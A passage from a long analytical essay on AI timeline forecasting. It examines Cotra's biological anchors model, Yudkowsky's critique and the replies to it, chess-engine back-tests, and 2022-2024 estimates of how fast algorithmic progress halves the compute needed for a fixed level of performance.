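This is hard to quantify. The image classifiers behind Cotra's halving times were all neural networks trained in broadly similar ways, so they provide little evidence about how often an unfamiliar method will replace a familiar one, or how much less compute the new method will need.

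In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist trying to predict when the first spaceship will be built. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist assumes that a spaceship must be as big as the Moon. The largest ship of 1858 is about 200 meters long, and ship lengths double every 18 years. Using a deliberately wrong figure for the Moon's size, he calculates that spaceships will arrive in 2052. His mistake is to extrapolate ship length, which has little to do with the problem, because spaceflight requires someone to invent the rocket.

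The analogy is a good caricature of forecasting by hardware alone, but it is unfair to Cotra in one respect, which Alexander also discusses. A bigger ship gets nobody closer to space, whereas more compute can make up for missing knowledge. Someone with unlimited compute could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, or look for intelligent programs by rerunning evolution. Yudkowsky's point is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to make up for a given lack of knowledge.

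Even a new method that isn't very exotic could upset the calculation. Yudkowsky's example is mixture-of-experts, which trains smaller networks separately and combines them. He didn't expect it to succeed, but said that if it did, it would still count as deep learning and could easily reduce compute requirements faster than Cotra's halving times. In that case, the objections about the rate and about the method would be largely the same.

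### Can a worthless estimate be predictably too high?

Late in the essay, the OpenPhil character finds an inconsistency. Yudkowsky has said that the 2050 forecast is predictably too late, because people will find methods that need less compute than the one Cotra based her estimate on. He has also said that her method probably wouldn't work. He suspects that a GPT language model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3.

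OpenPhil replies that Yudkowsky's objection holds only if a brain-sized network would produce AGI with about the estimated amount of compute. The estimate is then a soft upper bound, meaning that the true requirement is probably lower, and methods that need less compute make the forecast too late, as he says. But if a brain-sized network wouldn't work, the true requirement could as easily be higher than the estimate as lower, so nobody can call the forecast predictably too late.

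Yudkowsky admits that there is "some justice to that" and revises his position. He now claims that the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive and, separately, that his own view of AI leads him to expect it earlier than Cotra does.

The revised position is consistent, because someone can dismiss the biological anchors estimate as uninformative and still believe, on other evidence, that AGI will arrive sooner than the estimate implies. But after this concession, the objection to biological anchors no longer gives any reason to expect AGI sooner, and anyone who wants that conclusion has to argue for it separately.

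Yudkowsky does offer some separate reasons, one of which concerns researchers' incentives. He argues that if deep learning works quickly, AGI arrives before 2050, and if it doesn't, thousands of clever people have three decades to find something better, which he considers "enough time for some big paradigm shifts". Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that no such shift had occurred but that his reasoning about both cases had held up. The argument still has a logical gap, because deep learning might have stalled and the next big idea might have taken fifty years. The essay's only basis for ruling this out is his sense of how fast the field moves.

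His other reason uses the biological numbers he rejects. He suggests that in 1960, the way to get AGI from an unlimited computer with the fewest operations would have been to rerun evolution, which would take 10^43. By 2020 gradient descent had reduced this by about ten orders of magnitude. If research keeps moving the requirement away from the computation needed to rerun evolution and toward the computation needed to run one brain, Cotra's estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. He says this is a clever argument for people who insist on using biology, and that he doesn't rely on it himself. Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's model already works this way, since it includes a range of anchors and falling requirements.

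Alexander thinks the possibility of new methods could mean that AGI comes later than forecast as well as earlier. The next method might need more compute than deep learning, just as deep learning needs more than Moravec had in mind, or the necessary idea might take a century to find. Yudkowsky himself considers Moravec's date too early. The OpenPhil character in his dialogue similarly says that a person with Yudkowsky's views in 1988 would have told Moravec to expect AGI before 2010. Yudkowsky answers that this is "not a critique I give zero weight". He had called Moravec's figure an overestimate of the compute a mind needs if its designers know exactly what they are doing, but that doesn't show how long designers take to learn.

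Uncertainty doesn't favor later dates. A character named Humbali argues that if Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move toward 2050, because a wider spread of dates is more modest. Yudkowsky asks him to consider someone whose median is 50,000 years away. That spread is much wider, but it isn't modest, because it implies about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years. Doubt about the compute requirement should widen a forecast, and can add probability to the next ten years as well as to the distant future.

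### Karnofsky's reply: a cheaper route only brings the date forward

Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, replied on December 23, 2021. He said that most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at the assumption that AGI will come from the deep learning of 2020, which the report doesn't make. Cotra had estimated the cost of one route to AGI. Karnofsky argued that by the time somebody can afford that route, developers will have taken either it or a cheaper one. On this argument, new methods can make AGI arrive sooner than the forecast but not later.

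R, as defined above, is a minimum, so it can't be higher than the compute needed by any one method that works. This is a good answer to the objection that AGI will come by a different method, because a forecaster doesn't have to know which method will produce AGI to say that it will need no more compute than the one already proposed.

All of this assumes that the AI method whose compute requirements were estimated would work. Yudkowsky thought this assumption "not only tentative but probably false", while Karnofsky thought a slightly modified version of it was tentative and probably true. Karnofsky had in mind something fairly close to GPT-3's design, with far more compute and decades for researchers to invent improvements and build better training environments. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, which favors his view, although developers achieved this partly with techniques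 that GPT-3 lacked. Karnofsky also doubted that a new approach would displace deep learning by 2040. He suspected that AI research had changed direction so often before 2012 because it was making less progress.

The evolution anchor gives a much looser bound, but one that is harder to dispute. Karnofsky saw good reason to believe people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. A skeptical commenter on his reply asked what important conclusion anyone could draw from such a huge number. Another commenter answered that if $1,000 and a few hours were enough to match all of evolution's computation, it would be strange to expect AGI to remain centuries away.

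A distant upper limit can also affect the odds in the near term. Suppose someone knows only that the requirement lies between today's compute and an upper limit, and spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude then has a 5% chance of containing the requirement if the limit is 20 orders away, and a 2.5% chance if it is 40 away. But the even spread is a guess, and it affects the result as much as the limit does. The limit is also less certain than it looks, because rerunning evolution would require simulating the animals' surroundings as well as their brains, in an unknown amount of detail.

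The greatest weakness of Karnofsky's reply is that it defends only an upper bound, while the report claims more. An upper bound in the 2050s is compatible with AGI in 2028, 2035 or 2050. The report gives probabilities for each period, and Cotra recommended reading them as "a rough central estimate", neither especially cautious nor especially bold. She thought undiscovered methods and practical obstacles roughly cancelled out. Her judgment may have been reasonable, but the argument that AGI might be reached with less compute doesn't support it. If the estimate is only an upper bound, Yudkowsky is right that the model can't show how much earlier AGI will come.

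Karnofsky was more persuasive about the brain's 20 watts. He said he would take a forecast based on electric power seriously if AI improved reliably as it used more power, if machines showed insect-like abilities at roughly the power of an insect's brain and were just coming within reach of the human brain's consumption, and if no better measure were available. He thought that computation met these conditions and power didn't. This is a fair reason to treat the two differently, since researchers had seen performance rise with compute. But it shows only that compute matters, not that AGI needs about as much of it as the brain uses.

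Yudkowsky also mocked the report's forecast by citing Platt's Law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that people always predict AI in thirty years' time. Cotra's report, written in 2020, gave 2050, and Yudkowsky suggested that adjustable parameters had made it possible to arrive at that date. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years away and that others had read the same report and arrived at 15 years or less. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion, fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts and found that it didn't match Platt's Law very well. The match improved when he left out every prediction later than 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years away.

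Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, objected to the essay's subtitle, "The Trick That Never Works". He said that one has to compare a method with other methods to show that it fails, and he thought forecasts like Moravec's had done relatively well. Neither side had many forecasts to use as evidence. The coincidence with Platt's Law is a reason to examine closely how Cotra chose her weights, but it is not evidence about whether anyone can estimate required compute.

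### Shulman's reply: much of the software follows from the hardware

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, wrote the essay's highest-voted comment. He agreed that AI progress depends on compute, research labor and time, and that a good model would include all three. But he thought compute deserved the most attention because it had grown fastest, by many orders of magnitude, while the labor going into AI had grown by only a few.

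Shulman also argued that advances in hardware cause some of the growth in knowledge. With more compute, researchers can run more experiments, and they take an interest in methods that would have been useless on smaller machines. If he is right, Yudkowsky's division between a hardware trend that people can graph and a knowledge trend that they can't is too sharp, because the hardware graph also carries some information about knowledge.

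This would change the arithmetic of the forecast. Suppose that every doubling of available compute leads researchers to methods that cut the requirement by k halvings. Then 1/h equals k/d, and the formula becomes

wait = G × d / (1 + k).

For the same ten-order gap, the wait is 22 years if compute doubles every year and k is one half. If hardware and spending slow down, compute might double only every two years. The wait then doubles to 44 years if progress in methods depends on compute and slows too, but it is only 33 years if methods keep halving the requirement every two years. On Shulman's view, the hardware trend therefore matters even more than it seems to in Cotra's model. Shulman drew a similar conclusion, putting extra probability on the following decade or so, when spending on compute was rising fast, and less on each later year if that growth ended.

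Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Shulman could not set labor aside just because it had grown slowly, because a research team of constant size keeps making discoveries and so steadily improves algorithms. She also doubted that more compute could ever have made up for the missing ideas, and asked whether anyone thought that Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

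Mark Xu, another commenter, tried to reconcile the two views. He suggested that each algorithm improves with more compute over a certain range, after which the returns drop off steeply. At small scales, old and new algorithms perform about equally well. New algorithms matter mainly because their range extends further, so performance can keep rising as hardware improves. On this account, one can credit most of the progress to compute, even though the extra compute would have achieved little without the new algorithms.

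In Kosoy's summary, this idea rests on two assumptions. The first is that researchers find suitable algorithms soon after the hardware for them arrives, so that ideas are never the main bottleneck. The second is that performance depends smoothly on compute even when the algorithms change, which she saw no reason to expect. She added that the idea might justify using the brain's computation as an upper bound, but not the neural-network anchors to which Cotra gave most of the weight. Those anchors assume that current algorithms keep working at the scale of a brain, but they might stop working before that scale.

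Charlie Steiner, also in the comments, accepted that software adapts to hardware, but replied that better software might still change the hardware needed for AGI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware improves.

Shulman's argument gives a good reason to graph hardware carefully, and it weakens the premise that the growth of knowledge is entirely hidden. He acknowledged that when compute and labor rise together, their history alone can't show which contributed more, and he pointed to experiments that try to separate their effects. But his argument doesn't establish a value for k. It also leaves the starting requirement as uncertain as before, because knowing that compute drove most past progress isn't enough to work out how much more is needed.

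### Kokotajlo's reply: keep the framework and replace the anchors

Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that Cotra's dates were too late, but he didn't think this was a reason to start again. When he used her model, he entered his own probabilities for how much compute would be enough with 2020 methods, rather than using the six anchors directly. He based those probabilities on the anchors and everything else he knew about AI. Someone who expects a sudden change of method or a shortage of data can factor that in too.

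He thought that about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 methods, whereas Cotra gave this about a 50% chance. He argued more from engineering than from biology. He had written a thought experiment about what researchers could build with twelve more orders of magnitude of compute, and challenged skeptics to explain why every project in it would fail. This argument doesn't depend on claims about brains, so it avoids Yudkowsky's objection that brains and AIs use computation differently, but it still concerns systems that nobody has built.

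Kokotajlo also rejected the advice to do without a forecast. Yudkowsky thought that people should adopt plans that would work with two years' warning of AGI or less. Kokotajlo agreed that such plans were necessary, but argued that people also need some probabilities, however rough, to decide whether to start a long degree or which research project to take on.

Adam Shimi, who defended the essay in the same discussion, answered that its main argument applies even to forecasts that discard the anchors. As Shimi read it, Yudkowsky's argument is that nobody can know how much compute AGI requires without knowing how to turn compute into AGI, and anybody who knows that is already close to building it. Kokotajlo's probabilities must be based on something, and Shimi saw no new evidence for them.

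Shimi is right that the framework can't produce this evidence, but he asks for too much. People often estimate useful limits on the resources needed to make something before they know how to make it. They can show that some method would probably work with a given amount, as Kokotajlo tried to do for compute, or observe that attempts with less have failed, as Cotra did when she ruled out compute requirements below AlphaStar's. Such limits may be wide, but they are better than nothing.

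Kokotajlo later recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each parameter to what he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could yield 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that he thought the model had changed his own intuitions, although he accepted that intuitions play a central role.

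The 20-year difference shows how little the framework settles by itself, though a model isn't faulty just because different inputs give different answers. Two people can use the framework to find which numbers they disagree about, but they need evidence from outside it to find out whose are closer.

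## Could older methods have matched newer ones with more compute?

One way to check a halving time is to compare it with the history of AI. If better methods halve required compute every h years, methods that are n years old should be able to match a new result with 2^(n/h) times as much compute. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky ran this check on Cotra's halving times and found the results absurd.

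### The arithmetic of the back-test

Yudkowsky assumed that compute requirements halve every two to three years and gave three examples of what this would imply. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, uses a 2017 network design called the transformer. Researchers should have been able to match it without transformers or any later invention, using only about twice the compute. Programs built with 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016. They should also have been able to match any deep learning result of 2021 with about 50 times the compute.

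| Result to match | Age of the old methods | Yudkowsky's multiple | Halving every 3 years | Halving every 2 years | Halving every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 years | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| AlphaGo | 10 years | 8 to 16 | 10 | 32 | 180 |
| Any 2021 result | 15 years | 50 | 32 | 180 | 2,400 |

Yudkowsky's figures for the two longer gaps fit a halving time of roughly two and a half to three years. A two-year halving time would give considerably larger multiples.

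The last column uses the halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers, which is arguably the fairer test. Cotra lengthened that figure because nobody could work directly on a transformative model, but researchers did work directly on Go and language models. By her reasoning, the compute needed for those tasks should have halved more often than every two to three years.

A faster rate doesn't remove Yudkowsky's objection, though. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were just starting to publish a way to prepare a multilayered network for training, one layer at a time. Before that, the signals that adjust a network's connections tended to vanish or explode as they passed through the layers. Yudkowsky says that making networks wider didn't help much then and making them deeper didn't work at all. A researcher with 50 or even 2,400 times more compute would have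 had no good way to use it. Yudkowsky doubts that any increase researchers could have afforded would have been enough.

In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander took the test to mean that Cotra's model covers normal scientific progress but leaves out paradigm shifts. That seems right for the two examples that start in 2006. The GPT-2 example is much milder, and a factor of two is too small to test cleanly. Hernandez and Brown often measured a two- to fourfold gain in efficiency just from smoothing the schedule that controls how quickly a network learns.

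### Replies from Cotra and Kokotajlo

Cotra replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that she thought a team of good researchers could have reached GPT-level performance a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo's level several years earlier with significantly more. She wasn't sure of the exact ratios. Her "several years" is well short of the decade in Yudkowsky's Go example.

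Her answer relies on her definition of a year's requirement, which gives the team two to five years to develop software. On that definition, the GPT-2 example does not test her answer, because researchers who started from the methods of early 2017 had GPT-2 itself two years later, with no extra compute. Yudkowsky's version is stricter because it allows only the methods available at the starting date.

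The 2006 examples are still a problem for the model, even with the extra time. A team with unlimited computers and a deadline of 2011 might have discovered much of deep learning early, especially if Shulman is right that more compute leads researchers to better methods. It might also have spent the five years on methods that failed. Cotra's definition is reasonable for a forecast, but it makes the answer depend on what an imaginary team would have invented rather than on what the old software could do.

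Kokotajlo guessed that Open Philanthropy would reply differently, saying that the halving time is an average and that progress on many tasks has been much faster. This is a fair answer to the claim that Cotra's model applies to "any modern feat" of deep learning. Go and text generation probably aren't typical tasks, since they are famous partly because progress on them was so dramatic.

Some evidence suggests that progress is usually less dramatic. Grace found that improvements in six areas of computing tended to be incremental, with gains from better algorithms 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. These figures may be too high for a typical task. According to Hernandez and Brown, Grace advised treating them as optimistic, partly because problems where progress is fast attract more attention.

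However, an average can hide the cases that matter most to Yudkowsky's argument, because sudden advances on individual problems can add up to a steady trend. Hernandez and Brown's figure for commercial optimization software, a halving every 13 months, comes from the total time to solve 1,892 problems. They attribute the trend's smoothness partly to pooling so many problems of different difficulty.

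The same benchmark gave each program at most 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, to solve a problem. Its average counted a failed attempt as taking 30,000 seconds, even if the program would have needed far longer. This rule made the older programs look better than they were. Without it, a single problem that an old program could never solve would have made the total infinite.

Anyone who averages over tasks therefore has to choose which tasks to include and how to treat failures. Yudkowsky anticipated this difficulty when he predicted that somebody in 2040 would say everything since 2020 had happened on trend, but that nobody could know in advance which trend that person would pick.

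### Old and new chess programs

Chess suits this kind of test because old programs still run, and anyone can run them on faster or slower computers. Playing strength is usually measured by Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent.

The researcher Hippke ran modern chess software on old hardware. In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke's 2020 write-up, estimates that the modern program Stockfish would have played at that level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, a gain of about two orders of magnitude in compute, or ten years. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts Stockfish 8's rating at about 3,400 under tournament conditions and still about 3,000 on a 1997 personal computer.

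Christiano used Hippke's results to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship. A competitor could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on compute by using Stockfish 8, or with far less than a thousandth by using modern hardware. Christiano concluded that by this measure software progress had been several times less important than hardware progress.

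Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, 21 years after 1995, so a fiftyfold gain means the compute needed to play at the 1995 level halved about every three years and nine months. That is slower than any of Cotra's halving times, except perhaps the lifetime anchor's, which is close at three and a half years. On this evidence alone, she overestimated how quickly better methods would reduce the compute needed.

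Christiano also wanted to see an old program on new hardware. Hippke chose Rebel 6, from a series that had won the world championship in 1992, and ran it against a recent Stockfish overnight. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Rebel lost all 1,000 games. The match showed that Rebel was much weaker, but not by how much. Based on ratings that Rebel had earned on a 1990s computer, Hippke expected it to draw only about one game in 2,199.

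Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Over the same period, the best processors available for under about $1,000 became only eight times faster. Running the 2013 version with eight times the compute closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap, depending on which of two rating lists the gap is taken from.

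A factor of 32 in eight years is equivalent to halving the required compute every 19 months, more than twice the rate for the 1995 target. Software progress may have sped up, but the two comparisons also use different targets. The first measures how much compute a new program needs to play as well as an old one, and the second measures how much an old program needs to play as well as a new one. Hippke tested the two Stockfish versions only in games of 30 seconds or less, so the factor of 32 might not hold for tournament play.

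### Why the ranking reverses for a modern target

Christiano pointed out that hardware looks more important than software only because the target is 1995 performance. With 2015 performance as the target, software looks much more important, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance".

Charlie Steiner suggested a rough formula that shows why. Looking at Hippke's graphs, he guessed that a program's rating rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of its compute, while better software adds rating points at a steady rate. If compute grows exponentially, its logarithm is proportional to time, t. Ignoring constants,

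rating = log(t) + t,

and the rating grows at a rate of 1/t + 1. The first term is the contribution from hardware, which shrinks as each new doubling of compute adds fewer points. The second is the contribution from software, which doesn't shrink. Hardware therefore dominates early on and software dominates later. Steiner warned that other problems would probably scale differently.

The effect can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that an old program needs 17 doublings of compute, starting from some tiny amount, to play at the 1995 level. Suppose a new program needs only two-thirds as many doublings for any given rating, which is how a fixed rating advantage works in Steiner's formula. The new program then reaches the 1995 level with 11.3 doublings, using about one-fiftieth of the compute.

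If hardware then improves a thousandfold, which adds ten doublings, the new program can use 27 doublings of compute. The old program would need 40.5 to match it, or nearly 12,000 times as much compute. The same software advantage is equivalent to 50 times as much compute at the old hardware level, which is much less than the thousandfold hardware improvement, but at the new level it is much more.

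The formula still favors old programs because it assumes they can improve forever, whereas real methods often level off. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes through its training images and only 79.1% after 90. ResNet-50, from 2015, reaches about 93%. Training AlexNet for longer would hardly have closed that gap, although a larger version might have done better.

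New methods can also be worse than old ones when run with little compute. Hippke found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than conventional programs do. A method that is better on modern hardware could therefore perform worse than an older one in a test on a 1994 computer.

This affects the evidence behind Cotra's halving times. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticizes Hernandez and Brown's approach for being sensitive to the exact benchmark and threshold. But small changes in the threshold have little effect on Hernandez and Brown's result. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, and the halving time would have been about 18 months instead of 16.

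The choice of target matters more, because the old method could already reach it. Hernandez and Brown started measuring only after AlexNet had demonstrated the ability, so their figure leaves out the progress that made AlexNet possible. They thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they observed.

### Xu and Kosoy on methods that stop improving

Kosoy raised the same problem using examples from outside chess. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the standard way for older game programs to skip unpromising moves, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in compute. She also doubted that support vector machines, a popular technique before deep learning, could match modern image classifiers with any amount of compute, given only the same training data.

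Xu replied to these questions by suggesting that each method has its own useful range of compute. He supported this with experiments comparing transformers with an older kind of language model. He also claimed that AlphaGo's method would be worth only about a factor of ten at small scales, but admitted that this was a guess.

To use this picture in a forecast, Xu proposed counting compute in "2020-equivalent" FLOP. The forecaster estimates how many of these a transformative model needs. As methods improve, each FLOP in a later year counts as N 2020-equivalent FLOP, and N grows along a fairly smooth exponential curve. If the model needs 10^35 2020-equivalent FLOP and N reaches 1,000 in 2040, a training run of 10^32 FLOP will be enough that year. Gains from today's methods may level off long before then, but Xu expected their replacements to keep N growing along the same curve.

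Kosoy asked what a 2020-equivalent FLOP meant. If it refers to the compute that actual 2020 methods would need, and those methods level off, the amount could be astronomical, or no amount might be enough. She wondered if Xu meant to extend the performance curve of 2020 methods past the point where they stop improving. That would require assuming that the curve keeps its shape when the methods change, which she had already questioned. It would also require knowing where a transformative model would sit on the curve. Chess programs have Elo ratings, but there is no "real life elo" that puts language models, people and future systems on one scale.

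Kokotajlo then offered his estimate that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 methods. Kosoy replied that she had asked what the quantity meant, not how large it was. He referred her to Cotra's definition of the 2020 requirement.

Cotra's definition answers Kosoy's question about meaning. It allows for 2020 methods never being enough, and Cotra assigned a 10% probability to requirements beyond the evolution anchor. Kosoy's objection is much stronger against Xu's version, which needs a number even when the old methods have stopped working. Xu conceded that the first step, estimating the 2020-equivalent requirement, might fail as badly as estimating how many watts AGI would need by 1950 standards.

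Xu credits most of the progress to compute, but this is an accounting choice. If a new program on a new computer beats an old program on an old computer, and neither change alone would have been enough, no experiment can determine how much of the progress is due to each.

### When a single halving time makes sense

Let C(p) be the compute a method needs to reach performance level p. The gain from replacing an old method with a new one is

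E(p) = C_old(p) / C_new(p),

and if the replacement took n years, the halving time at that level is n / log2 E(p). A single halving time describes the change of method only if E is the same at every level.

There is no general reason for an algorithm's efficiency gain to be the same at every scale of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency at about 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at about 10^25. If researchers took ten years to find it, the halving time for compute requirements would be ten years when measured at the smaller scale and one year at the larger.

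When the old method can't reach the target, E is infinite. Counting brute force as an old method, such as searching every possible game of Go, makes E finite but not much more useful. If a new method needed 10^40 times less compute than brute force and took ten years to find, the requirement would have halved about every four weeks, a rate nobody should expect to continue for another decade.

Forecasters could instead compare each method with its immediate successor, at a level of performance both can reach, and multiply the gains together. Two successive tenfold gains would count as a hundredfold gain. Economists link price indexes in a similar way across decades in which the goods on sale have changed. Chaining gains this way always gives a finite rate, and it is probably the best interpretation of Xu's N. But it doesn't show that the oldest method could match the newest with 100 times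 the compute, which Yudkowsky's back-test requires.

A halving time is well defined for a fixed target that both old and new methods can reach. AGI is roughly a fixed target, so if 2020 methods could produce it with some finite amount of compute, the compute requirement has an average halving time from 2020 onward. But forecasters can't assume that this halving time matches those for image classifiers or chess programs, whose targets the old methods could already reach.

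If 2020 methods level off before AGI, both of Cotra's main inputs are wrong. Her estimate of the 2020 compute requirement is far too low, which makes her forecast too early. Her halving times are also far too long, because the requirement will drop sharply once somebody finds a method that works, and this makes her forecast too late. Someone who shortens the halving time because new methods can do what old ones can't should therefore also raise the starting requirement, and the resulting date could be earlier or later than hers.

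## Measured halving times for image and language models, 2022 to 2024

Cotra's halving times of 24 to 42 months rested mainly on six image classifiers. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers estimated from hundreds of published models that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every nine months for image classifiers and about every eight months for language models. Both estimates have wide margins of error and depend on the assumption that an old method keeps improving as long as it gets more compute, which Yudkowsky's back-test calls into question.

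Researchers often state the rate as a yearly factor instead of a halving time. If required compute halves every h months, a year of progress divides it by 2^(12/h). A halving time of eight months gives a yearly factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Conversely, h = 12 / log2(yearly factor), so a threefold gain each year means that required compute halves about every seven and a half months.

| Halving time | Yearly factor | Gain over ten years | Where the figure comes from |
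|---|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 1.2 | 7 | Cotra's slowest anchor |
| 30 months | 1.3 | 16 | Near the middle of Cotra's range |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 32 | Cotra's fastest anchors |
| 16 months | 1.7 | 180 | Hernandez and Brown, images |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 10,000 | 2022 estimate, images |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 33,000 | 2024 estimate, language |

### Fitting one equation to many models

Hernandez and Brown retrained each network they compared, which is impractical for large language models. Researchers can instead collect published results and estimate statistically how a model's performance depends on its size, training data and date.

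This approach starts from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's errors to the resources used to train it. Researchers at DeepMind published the most widely used one in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A and B are constants, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow.

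Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added the calendar to this formula. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of text more useful every year, and replaced N and D with effective amounts:

N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y0)).

Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are growth rates. After one year of progress, a developer can reach the same loss with e^a times fewer parameters and e^b times less data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the required compute falls by a factor of e^(a+b) and the halving time in years is

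h = ln 2 / (a + b).

The fit estimates how much the loss falls with each passing year and how much it falls with more parameters or data. Dividing the first effect by the second gives the growth rates, a for parameters and b for data. For data, the 2024 estimates were 0.036 for the year and 0.040 for the amount of text, so b is 0.90. For parameters, they were 0.004 and 0.068, so a is 0.06. The sum is 0.96, which gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months differs slightly because it is the median from refitting the equation to many resampled versions of the data.

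This equation assumes that a network from 2012 can reach any loss above E if it is large enough and has enough data, and that a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute at every level of performance. These assumptions make the halving time well defined, but they also mean the equation can't represent older networks that stop improving, if any do.

### Image classifiers

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) had already used a similar method on 124 models tested on ImageNet. They modeled accuracy rather than loss, and used training compute instead of parameter count because compute fitted the data better. Most papers didn't report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu usually estimated it from a network's design and the number of images it processed.

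"Algorithmic progress in computer vision" (2022) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of image classification performance halved every 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. Nearly all the gain came from using compute, rather than data, more efficiently.

This is almost twice as fast as the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured on the same benchmark. Erdil and Besiroglu gave two explanations. One was that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and harder targets show faster progress. Their own estimates give this only limited support:

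| Accuracy to match (first guess correct) | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

AlexNet scores about 63% on this measure. With that score as the target, their method still gives a halving time less than half of Hernandez and Brown's. The halving time changes little until the target passes 84%. At 88%, slightly above what the best models had reached without extra training images, it falls to less than a month. Chess programs showed a similar pattern.

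Their other explanation was that Hernandez and Brown had missed the benefits of better software libraries. But such libraries mostly help chips perform operations faster, not reduce the number of operations. The difference may be noise, since 16 months is well within an interval that runs from under four months to over 25.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged that their fit was fragile. In some versions of their statistical model, very different sets of values explained the data about equally well. They also assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few early models to estimate a changing one, and they warned readers not to conclude that progress had actually been constant. The study therefore doesn't show that the trend was smooth, which matters as much to a forecaster as how fast it was.

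### Language models

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models. They had all the information needed for the equation for 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. The models' training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude. The performance data came from three standard tests of text prediction, two based on Wikipedia articles and one on an older collection called Penn Treebank.

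A scaling law can account for progress over time in many ways. It could assume that better methods save only data or only parameters, or that they change the exponents. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting the equation to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing result. Their preferred version was among the best and had the advantage of giving a single rate for all three tests. It accounted for about 91% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to.

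The first version of the paper, from March 2024, reported a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. There is good evidence that some progress occurred, with newer models predicting text better than their size and data would suggest. When Ho and colleagues removed the date from their equation, its average squared error on held-out results rose by about a third.

The size of the improvement is harder to establish. For the version presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in their data and accounted more fully for the disagreement between different forms of the equation. Their preferred form of the equation now gave a halving time of 6.1 months. The median across all the forms was 7.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. They still summarized the result as a halving "approximately every 8 months", but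 with an interval of about 2 to 22 months instead of 5 to 14.

That interval, from two to 22 months, corresponds to yearly factors from 64 down to 1.5. Over ten years, a 22-month halving time reduces required compute by a factor of about 40, and a two-month halving time by a factor of 10^18. Ho and colleagues said the two-month figure was hard to believe, and it is. The 22-month figure is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to correct Cotra's forecast, because it is only slightly shorter than the halving times she assumed for her fastest anchors.

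Ho and colleagues also made a cruder check that doesn't depend on the equation. They measured how much less compute later models used to match the performance of a well-known model. In the first version of the paper, this gave halving times of about 6 months for GPT-2, 7 for Gopher (a 2021 DeepMind model) and 15 for Megatron-LM (a 2019 Nvidia model). The final version reports only two such comparisons, with halving times of about 12 and 17 months, roughly two to three times as long as the preferred estimate of 6.1 months. Each comparison relies on a handful of models, but it measures savings that developers actually achieved.

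The data are too limited to show whether progress was steady. Ho and colleagues split the period at each year from 2016 to 2020 and estimated the rate of progress before and after each split. Progress looked faster after every split, but the difference was slight except for 2017, when it was large, and there were too few models to detect a moderate change. When they excluded transformers, the estimate was too noisy to show any progress.

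### What the transformer was worth

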